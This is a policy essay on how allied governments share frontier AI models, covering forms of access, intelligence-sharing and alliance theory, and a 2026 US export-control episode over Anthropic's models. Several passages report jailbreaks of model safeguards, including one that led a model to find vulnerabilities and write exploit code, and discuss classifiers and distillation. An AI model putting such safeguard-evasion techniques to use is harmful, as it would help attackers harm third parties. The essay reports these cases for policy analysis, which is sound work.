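# Trust and verification when allies share access to frontier AI models

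## What allies share and what each side fears

Governments whose companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models must decide whether their allies may use those models, and on what terms. The decision is hardest for models that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, because the ability that helps an ally repair its own networks could also help a thief break into someone else's. Claude Mythos, a family of models from the US company Anthropic, is the leading case. In testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). European governments pressed for access. Stanciuc reported in July, in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), that Washington decides which allies get such models and that only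 a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could run evaluations at first. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 by September, after negotiations described in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

Granting such a request can mean allowing use of a model or handing over the model itself. ENISA was only allowed to use a model, and most of the difficulties of sharing depend on which of the two is granted.

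### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) apply the term to systems such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. They note that a few firms in the United States and China produce the best of these models. The supplier state is the state whose law governs the developer and which can permit or forbid sharing. The partner state is the allied or friendly state that receives access.

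Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable disk. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. With remote access, inference happens on the developer's computers, so users send questions and receive answers over a network without getting a copy of the weights.

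Safeguards block or limit a model's high-risk functions, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers train some safeguards into the weights and run others as separate programs that screen requests. A screening program gives no protection once someone else has the weights and can run the model without it.

### Five forms of access

The least a supplier can share is a set of test results. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government bodies that test frontier models, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski give the main figures. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading US models reached step 28.5. The strongest US models completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, while Kimi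 K3 completed it in one. The testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. An allied ministry can use such an assessment to judge how worried to be, but not to find the security flaws in its own power grid.

Commercial access is ordinarily remote and comes with safeguards. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 this way in June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen the traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in under 5% of sessions. Even a low average matters to a team defending a network, because the redirected requests are the ones it most needs to make.

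Such teams want remote access with some safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards. It went first to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of vetted access for cyber defence. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* put the programme at roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic also planned to give biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. A supplier can therefore unlock one function at a time. Because the setting is on the supplier's own servers, it can also lock the function again without changing anything the partner owns.

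Running a copy in the partner's territory is a bigger step, even if the supplier seals the equipment. Under this arrangement, called black-box supply, the partner may use the equipment but may not open, copy or study it. The partner can keep its queries at home and is less exposed to a severed connection. The supplier can no longer see most of what the model is doing and has to rely on a seal in someone else's building.

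Giving an ally the full weights also removes the seal. Moonshot scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for late July 2026, making them available to anyone, including allies, rivals and criminals. One government could instead share weights with another under a treaty that provides for inspectors, but control would then depend on the partner's promises rather than on the technology.

| Form of access | What the supplier can still see | What it can change | What it can take back |
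|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | Who receives the report | What the next report covers | Nothing that the partner has already read |
| Remote access with safeguards | Queries and answers, for as long as it keeps records | The model, the safeguards and the price, at any time | All access, at once |
| Remote access with some safeguards lifted | The same, including the most sensitive queries | The same, and the list of unlocked functions | The unlocked functions alone, or all access |
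| Sealed copy in the partner's territory | Whatever the seal reports, for example which software is running | The copy, if the partner accepts updates | Use of the copy, if it needs keys that the supplier renews |
| Full possession of the weights | Nothing, unless the partner admits inspectors | Later versions only | Later versions and support only |

One ally may need several of these at once. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, distinguishes governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators that test its safety, and defenders who want to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Test results may be enough for a minister deciding how to regulate a model, but they won't be enough for the same country's cyber agency.

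### Fears on both sides

Suppliers tend to focus on whether the other party is reliable. J. B. Webb, reviewing *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* for the CIA's journal on intelligence, admitted to having usually thought about the reliability of Washington's partners, until WikiLeaks published masses of US military and diplomatic documents and gave those partners reason to question Washington's.

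The supplier of a frontier model most fears theft through a partner's weak security, which can happen even if the partner intends no harm. Leicht's May 2026 essay *Cut Off* argues that weights in an unsecured data centre are a substantial vulnerability, and that many countries outside the United States have not started thinking about how to secure theirs.

Retransfer means passing a shared capability or its products to a third party without consent. It requires a decision by someone on the partner's side, but not possession of the weights. An agency with only remote access to Mythos could give another country a list of unrepaired flaws that the model had found. The supplier also fears use outside the agreed terms, such as an agency using a model for attack after receiving it for defence. A further fear for the supplier is distillation, which Leicht considers more pressing than outright theft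 because it needs only a large number of the model's answers, which are what customers pay for.

The partner's most obvious fear is losing access. After a US export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable its two newest models for every customer, Woodward and Rogoyski concluded that access to such models is a privilege the producing state can revoke within days. The state's reason may have nothing to do with AI. Leicht observes that the Trump administration uses American leverage in one area to win concessions in another, threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade, and expects some US administration to use model access the same way.

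Surveillance is a less discussed worry. A partner that asks a model to search its government software for flaws gives the supplier both the software and, in the model's answers, a list of its weak points. Anthropic made 30-day retention of all traffic a condition of using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It promised to use the data only for safety purposes, to log every time a person accessed it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. This did not fully reassure the consultancy Forrester, whose *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* calls safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was offering business customers new safeguards that it described as equivalent to keeping no data. The offer suggests that customers had objected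 to the retention rule.

The partner may also fear that someone has tampered with the product. A supplier could deliver a model that overlooks certain security flaws or gives weaker answers to certain customers. Fable 5 already routes some requests to an older model and tells the user so. The same mechanism could reroute requests without telling the user, who would find this hard to prove with only remote access. Leicht writes that an intelligence agency such as the US National Security Agency, if it keeps a stock of undisclosed flaws for its own operations, would want to know which of them a new model can find before everyone repairs them. Such an agency would benefit even more from a version that missed those flaws when an ally ran it. This last point is conjecture that Leicht does not make, but a cautious partner has to consider it.

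Withdrawal announces itself. Retransfer, surveillance and tampering can all go on for years while both governments praise the partnership.

### Defection and hierarchy

Intelligence services have long worked with partners they cannot check. In 2007, the political scientist James Igoe Walsh developed a theory of this problem in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*. He defines defection as breaking an agreement to share fully and honestly, which either side can do. A recipient defects by giving shared intelligence to a third party, whether on purpose or because a foreign agent has infiltrated its service. A sender defects by inventing, altering or withholding intelligence, or by exaggerating how good its sources are.

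States usually guard against broken promises through transparency and reputation, but both work badly in intelligence sharing. Intelligence services hide their methods even from other agencies of their own government, and a state that publicly accuses a partner has to reveal what the two were sharing. Wary states still often share a great deal, and Walsh explains that they do so by building a hierarchy. The dominant state gains the right to interpret the agreement, to oversee how the junior partner carries it out, and to punish a breach without facing retaliation. The junior partner gets intelligence, money or protection in return. Walsh expects this bargain when the gains from cooperation are large, defection would do serious harm, and the burden of oversight is acceptable.

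His two cases come from the early Cold War. The United States badly wanted what West German intelligence knew about Soviet forces but doubted the loyalty of the people who knew it. So the CIA placed its own staff in every department of the Gehlen Organization, the forerunner of the West German foreign intelligence service, received all its reports, learned the names of its personnel and paid for much of its work. Britain's interests were closer to America's and its arrangement was looser, but American personnel still worked at British listening sites with direct access to most of the raw signals, and the United States paid the larger share of the costs. Each side expected the other to share most of what it collected, so any American attempt to withhold material would have been a clear sign of bad faith. It remains unclear whether the two countries' limits on spying against each other covered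 their communications.

The British case is more persuasive than the West German one because hierarchy is more surprising there. West Germany had just emerged from occupation and could hardly refuse. Most of the documents are American, so they are better evidence of why Washington wanted control than of why its partners tolerated it.

Much of the theory carries over to frontier models. The CIA had to put officers in German offices to oversee its partner and credibly threaten punishment. A developer that offers remote access can do both from its own servers, because it can watch the traffic, decide what the rules mean and close an account. Sealed copies and full possession weaken that built-in hierarchy, and a supplier that agrees to either will want to restore it by other means.

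The comparison with intelligence sharing is weaker when it comes to what the junior partner contributes. Walsh notes that dominant states reassure their partners by coming to depend on them, through a division of labour or jointly run listening posts. West Germany could offer refugees to interview and a border with the Soviet bloc, whereas most governments that ask for Mythos can offer only money. The United Kingdom is a partial exception. Anthropic reports that AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating Fable 5's safeguards, within a brief initial testing window. Developers have good reason to want that kind of help, but few countries can provide it.

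### Abandonment and entrapment

Walsh's partners fear being cheated. Military allies also fear the commitment itself. Glenn Snyder (1984) describes these fears in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* with two terms he credits to Michael Mandelbaum. He uses "abandonment" to mean an ally's failure to honour a specific obligation, and "entrapment" to mean an ally dragging a state into a conflict that serves the ally's interests and not its own. Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, explains why a state cannot simply reduce both dangers. Unconditional support makes abandonment less likely but emboldens the ally to take risks. Keeping a distance protects against those risks but gives the ally a reason to look for a more dependable partner.

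With AI, entrapment would start when a partner used an American model to attack a third country's networks. If the victim traced the attack to the model, Washington would be drawn into a dispute it had not chosen. A supplier that spots such an attack can stop it midway if the partner has remote access, might be able to stop it if the partner has a sealed copy, and cannot stop it once the partner has the weights. The risk of abandonment falls as access increases, because a partner that holds the weights can no longer lose the model it has. Snyder's dilemma therefore hardly arises when allies share only test results and becomes severe when a partner holds the weights.

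Snyder also observed that a weak, ambiguous commitment strengthens a state's bargaining power over its ally. That helps explain why a supplier state might resist a written guarantee of access even when it has no plan to cut anyone off. In his account, partners also have some leverage, because the stronger ally depends less on its partner directly but still has a strategic interest in keeping the partner out of an adversary's hands. By the same reasoning, a supplier state has an interest in preventing hostile hackers from overrunning an ally's networks, whether or not that ally is a paying customer.

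There is little evidence of entrapment in wars. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which the United States fought for an ally emboldened by the American commitment to behave aggressively. Looser entanglement, such as concern for America's reputation for keeping its word, did contribute to the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. A cyber operation is cheaper and easier to deny than a war, so the lack of military cases is only modestly reassuring. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) point out that a weaker ally can fear entrapment too, since it has little control over its protector and still faces the consequences. An enemy might target a partner's data centre, for example, if it hosted a copy of a model that American forces relied on.

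The analogy with alliances is weakest on abandonment, which in Snyder's strict sense requires a broken obligation. NATO members have Article 5, which commits each of them to assist an ally under attack. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the allied users who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no contractual remedy. A partner can also fall behind even if no one withdraws its access, because others get the next version first.

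### A commercial product, and a firm in the middle

In both theories, states exchange things they control, but developers sell frontier models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, a token being a short piece of text. This revenue gives the developer a reason to grant access that no intelligence service has. The developer also has a commercial reason to refuse. Leicht stresses that serving a frontier model takes so much computing power that each new customer competes with the existing ones, which makes access close to zero-sum. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more country, so a large market could count on being served. With frontier models, a partner state might lose its place to a richer buyer even if no government decided to exclude it.

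The developer is also an actor. It holds the weights and the records of use, employs the people who understand the safeguards, and has its own views about whom to trust. RUSI finds that the laboratories set the terms of access ad hoc, and warns that without a common standard each laboratory will negotiate with governments alone, from a weak position. The results can look incoherent from abroad. On one day in early June 2026, Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos, partly to mend relations with European organisations, while the White House issued an order providing for the US government to preview new models first.

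For Walsh's theory, this means a partner has two possible defectors to worry about on the supplying side, the firm and its government. The firm can break a promise that its government wants it to keep, since a treaty between two states does not by itself bind the firm. The government can also forbid what the firm has promised, so a contract with the firm lasts only as long as the government allows.

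### When sharing pays

Walsh describes the decision to share as a weighing of benefits against the cost and likelihood of defection. If the danger is too great, the state asks whether oversight would be worth its price. The reasoning fits in a line of algebra. Let B be the supplier's yearly benefit from sharing, p the chance of a leak in a given year, and L the loss that a leak would cause. Sharing pays when

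B > p × L

Monitoring adds a yearly cost M and lowers the chance of a leak from p to q. Sharing with monitoring pays when

B > M + q × L

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the benefit of sharing is 10 a year, a leak would cost 300, and the yearly chance of a leak is 4%. The expected loss is 0.04 × 300 = 12, so sharing loses 2 a year on average and the supplier should refuse. If monitoring costs 2 a year and cuts the chance to 1%, the expected loss falls to 3 and sharing gains 10 − 2 − 3 = 5. With these figures, monitoring would be worth buying at any price below 7.

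The answer depends on how far monitoring lowers the yearly chance of a leak, which nobody knows. If it lowers the chance only to 3%, the gain of 5 becomes a loss of 1. Five years without a leak would not settle the question, because the probability of that is 82% if the yearly chance is 4% and 95% if it is 1%. The calculation should also count only the risk that sharing adds, since thieves may get the weights from the developer itself. American officials reasoned somewhat like this when Soviet agents were discovered in Britain. By Walsh's account, they kept sharing because they had concluded that Moscow had penetrated their own government about as thoroughly.

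A government may reasonably decline a gamble that favours it on average, because one leak would wipe out thirty years of benefit. But the loss should shrink as a stolen model ages and newer ones overtake it, so a single figure of 300 overstates the danger from last year's model.

The calculation also leaves out the harm from refusing access. RUSI expects that restrictions will push other countries towards models with freely available weights, many of them Chinese. An ally without good tools also stays easier to attack. If refusal caused the supplier a loss of 5 a year, even unmonitored sharing, with a loss of 2, would be better. The developer also collects the revenue from sharing, while other people would bear much of the damage from a leak.

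The calculation's largest omission is the partner's own gains and losses. The partner could lose access after it has come to depend on the model, and it would have to let a foreign company or government watch what it does. The monitoring that turns the supplier's loss of 2 into a gain of 5 may be the reason the partner declines.

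## Export licences and the power to withdraw access

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreigners' access to frontier models without a new law. The Commerce Department applied the existing US licensing system for exports with both civilian and military uses to Anthropic, and ordered the company to cut off foreigners. Within hours, nobody in any country, including the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

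### How an export licence reaches a model

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods and "technology", which they define as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Sending this information abroad electronically can require a licence, just as shipping a machine can.

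The regulations also apply inside the United States. If a company there releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to Canada, unless the engineer is a lawful permanent resident of the United States.

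BIS can bring an item under control by publishing a rule or, more quickly, by sending an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that certain exports now need a licence. The obligation begins at once, with no public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often before announcing a broader public restriction. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to sign off on the letters. S&P Global (2026) reported from the hearing that no interagency review preceded the letter to Anthropic.

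Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based that letter on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of this regulation odd, because it applies to specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign national. Commerce could reply that a user in a friendly country might pass access on. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry some factual basis, but know of no precedent for using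 the regulation to require licences worldwide.

### Is using a model an export?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things Commerce might have wanted to control: the models' weights, their most dangerous answers, or all use of the models. Weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had put them on the control list, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in 2025. But remote users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's own foreign employees, including researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

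Lutnick's letter is harder to explain as a control on dangerous answers. Working attack code could count as information necessary for developing a controlled hacking tool, so giving it to a foreigner could be an export. But the letter named the two models and did not mention particular kinds of answer or the controlled items they might help someone build.

That leaves use of the model, which the order restricted. To restrict it, BIS had to contradict its own earlier position. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had held that using software remotely, without receiving the software or its source code, is not an export. Cloud companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. In a 2016 rule, BIS had also explained that potential access to a technology is not a "release" because it does not reveal the technology, and asking Fable 5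 a question does not reveal its weights.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill was still pending in June, and both Rozenshtein and the lawyers at Mayer Brown take it as a sign that BIS lacked that power. The bill is weak evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The older opinions are stronger evidence because they come from BIS itself.

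Commerce's best argument would be that access slowly leaks technology through distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is less reassuring because Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on a large scale. But distillation takes a great many questions, so it would more easily justify a limit on volume, or checks on suspicious accounts, than a ban on a single question from a hospital in Oslo.

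Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the company dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access. The government therefore has a precedent for using such an order successfully, but no judge has examined it.

The change also matters to partner states for a practical reason. Tech Policy Press observes that Congress and BIS designed export controls for discrete transfers of identifiable items, whereas a frontier model is a service that customers use continuously. If a supplier loses its export licence, a factory abroad cannot buy another machine from it but keeps the ones it has. A ministry with remote access has no such equipment to fall back on, so if every question is a new export, a licence requirement can cut off a service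 the ministry already uses.

### The June directive and its reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Relations with Washington were already tense. Earlier that month the White House had asked the company to cut off SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, over alleged ties to China, which SK Telecom denied. Tom's Hardware, citing WIRED, reports that Anthropic complied immediately and that officials did not threaten export controls at that stage.

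Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He ordered Anthropic to obtain a separate licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story that News Times (2026) carried. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

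The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico, in a remark also quoted by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that export controls came only "after begging them for hours to work with us". Kessler later told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

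Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow trick that amounted to asking the model to read and repair some code, and complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence. After reviewing the report with Amazon and the government for two weeks, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the trick had led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, many less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

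Anthropic was not a neutral tester, since it had recently filed for a stock market listing, with a valuation above $900 billion. But it published a result that others can try to reproduce, while outsiders cannot check Kessler's assurance that the government makes its own independent assessments. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to go offline. A better argument for the administration is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so even if this jailbreak was harmless, a broader one would give the public Mythos's abilities. Anthropic concedes that nobody can make a model's safeguards perfectly robust.

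After daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that let organisations on an attached list use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list had more than 100 entries, all of them American, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5 therefore came back first, for a few users, while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed under export controls and was unavailable to everyone. In effect, Commerce had put more trust in a list of approved organisations than in Anthropic's classifiers. It had also stopped sorting people by nationality, since a French engineer at a listed American bank could now use Mythos 5 and an American at an unlisted European bank could not.

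Lutnick made no lasting promise, even to the organisations on the list. In the letter, he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, according to DW, which cites a letter that Reuters had seen, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary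 programming.

Allied users of Mythos 5 did not regain access that day. Anthropic announced that it was still coordinating with the government on extending access to other American and international partners, although it no longer legally needed a licence for any of them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days.

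### A voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the first letter. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary procedure for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. It does not mention allies, though it names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that agencies should help to obtain cyber tools.

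The June letters put pressure on developers to cooperate with a process that was officially voluntary. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. OpenAI had already adapted by releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June, at the government's request, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order was an involuntary preapproval regime from the start. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches much the same conclusion, though it allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

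Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen who received their strongest cyber models. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies and other bodies could have new ones, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that it gave approvals for releases. The two accounts may both be accurate, because officials can object to a recipient without formally approving a list, and after June few developers would ignore the objection. For an allied government, this arrangement is worse than an ordinary licensing office, because the ally has to apply to a company that may not be free to agree, while the government that can block access denies having a role.

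The administration finished the framework in August but chose not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for publication in September, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The text was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked whether it might rule out sharing models with other governments altogether. An American developer could therefore have agreed to terms that prevent it from serving an ally, and the ally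 would have no way to find out.

Commerce has shown that it can work in the open. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule the department issued in November that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. A chip buyer can look up whether its country is affected. Commerce issued the rule as an interim final rule, which lets an agency act first and take comments afterwards, so the need for speed does not by itself explain the secrecy about models.

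### Testing the case for control

The administration argues that wrongly shutting down a model deprives customers of it for some weeks, while wrongly leaving it running may let criminals break into a hospital or a power grid, which nobody can undo. On this view, the government should cut off access first and debate the decision afterwards. Remote access makes this possible because the supplier can restore the service as easily as it cut it off. Commerce's spokesman defended the episode in these terms, pointing out that the department had dealt with its concerns in two weeks.

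The argument for the shutdown works only if the shutdown removes the danger. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, as Anthropic found, the order deprived defenders of their best tool without hindering attackers. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. In an open letter, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

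Matthew Ferren discusses the effect on defenders in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. American models give defenders time to repair software before China has an equivalent, and Ferren cites estimates from June that China's best models were three to eight months behind. The listed American organisations went two weeks without Mythos 5, and allied defenders waited longer. Two weeks is about 15% of a three-month lead and 6% of an eight-month one, a real but not ruinous loss.

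Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the evidence and cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis. It also doubts that restrictions on valuable technology can fully prevent its spread. This doubt is in some tension with Ferren's point, because a head start for defenders is worth having only if restrictions can hold attackers back for a few months. Incomplete control might still achieve that.

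Ferren also argues that erratic restrictions are undermining the credibility of American AI abroad. Ferren reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. So far, allies have complained but returned to those models, and ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September. Allies had little choice because there was no comparable supplier, so their return is weak evidence of what they will buy or build over the next five years.

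Some Europeans read the June order as a kill switch aimed at them. Christakis rejects that reading in *The Anthropic episode* and sees a security problem that needs governance, even if the response was misguided or disproportionate. The first letter supports this view because Americans lost access too, but the second supports it less because Commerce restored service only to American organisations.

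Without published criteria, an ally cannot tell these explanations apart. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order, so a feud with the company was as plausible a motive as a flaw in its model. An ally that knew the threshold could check whether a model was near it and keep a second supplier ready. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could provide a threshold by deciding which technical features worry it, then publishing a control in an existing holding category of its list. Anthropic might not object, since days before the letter its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with third-party assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions.

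Better criteria would not have made the order less blunt, because Lutnick restricted access by nationality and Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities. Commerce could instead have targeted a function, by demanding tighter classifiers for cybersecurity requests while leaving the rest of Fable 5 running, and it eventually accepted roughly that.

Anthropic could also prepare for another such order by collecting proof of nationality from its users. Allies should not welcome this, because a ban that applied only to foreigners could last much longer. In June the government had reason to settle quickly because, as Rozenshtein observes, a long ban on a frontier model could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. A ban on foreigners alone would cost American companies less and would not affect American users.

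## Sorting countries, organisations and model functions into tiers

A supplier that shares a model abroad has to decide which foreign users to admit and what they can use it for. Governments and companies usually do this with tiers, which are classes of countries, organisations or model functions that are subject to the same access conditions. A country tier might include Norway but not Serbia. An organisation tier might admit one Norwegian power company but refuse another with worse security. A function tier might let companies search their own software for flaws but not develop cyberattacks.

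Each kind of tier addresses a different concern. Countries differ in their laws and loyalties, organisations in how well they protect what they hold, and model functions in how much harm they can do. A supplier that is worried about poorly secured servers but sorts by country will admit allies with weak security and exclude neutrals that would protect the model well.

### Full exchange with listed exceptions

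The United States and the United Kingdom signed the UKUSA Agreement in March 1946 to share signals intelligence, gathered largely by intercepting and decoding communications. They later extended it to Canada (1948) and to Australia and New Zealand (1956), according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The group is now called the Five Eyes.

Most arrangements for sharing secrets withhold information by default and list what may be shared, but UKUSA makes sharing the default. Each side promised to supply its communications intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine", as quoted in Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*.

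The exceptions depend on what a side wants to withhold. The Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), a draft from four months before the signing, separates products, such as intercepted messages and translations, from methods. A side could withhold a product only if the other agreed. It could withhold a method without agreement when its special interests required, but it had to notify the other side and describe the method well enough to convey its significance. The London Signal Intelligence Board's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a later revision, has the same two rules. Allies that use frontier models have no comparable right to be notified when something is withheld, and they cannot read the framework that may restrict what they receive.

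Both texts also forbid either side from dealing with a third party on communications intelligence without the other's consent. Britain's dominions counted as neither parties to the agreement nor third parties. Washington could make arrangements with any of them except Canada only through London or with London's approval.

Membership in the Five Eyes does not entitle a country to every document. American officials mark a document "REL TO USA, FVEY" if all five countries may have it and "NOFORN" if no foreigner may. Access depends on the document's marking as well as the country's membership, so a British analyst can read some American reports but not others.

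Exchange by default suits partners that each have something to offer, but most governments that want a frontier model have nothing to offer in return. The US government's rules for releasing military secrets are therefore a closer precedent.

### Five tests for a military secret

The US National Disclosure Policy starts from refusal. The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), a directive that applied the policy inside the Pentagon, divides this information into eight categories, among them equipment in service, applied research, production methods and military intelligence. The policy sets a maximum classification level for each eligible government in each category. A country can therefore receive secret manuals for operating a missile and nothing about how to build one. Even within those limits,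 a release has to pass five tests:

1. It is consistent with US foreign policy towards the recipient.
2. US military security permits it, allowing for the damage if the information leaks.
3. The recipient will protect the information substantially as well as the United States does.
4. The United States gains benefits at least equal to the value of the information.
5. The release contains only what its purpose requires.

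An official who wants an exception to the policy must argue each test in detail. To show that military security permits a release, the official must analyse whether the recipient could reverse engineer the item and whether the technology is available elsewhere. Anthropic's main argument against the June 2026 directive, that other models gave attackers the same help, would have belonged in that analysis. To show that the recipient will protect the item, the Department of Defense wants a security survey or a counterintelligence assessment. It does not accept a bare statement that earlier releases to the same government show no sign of a leak, since a few years without a known leak are weak evidence that a partner is secure.

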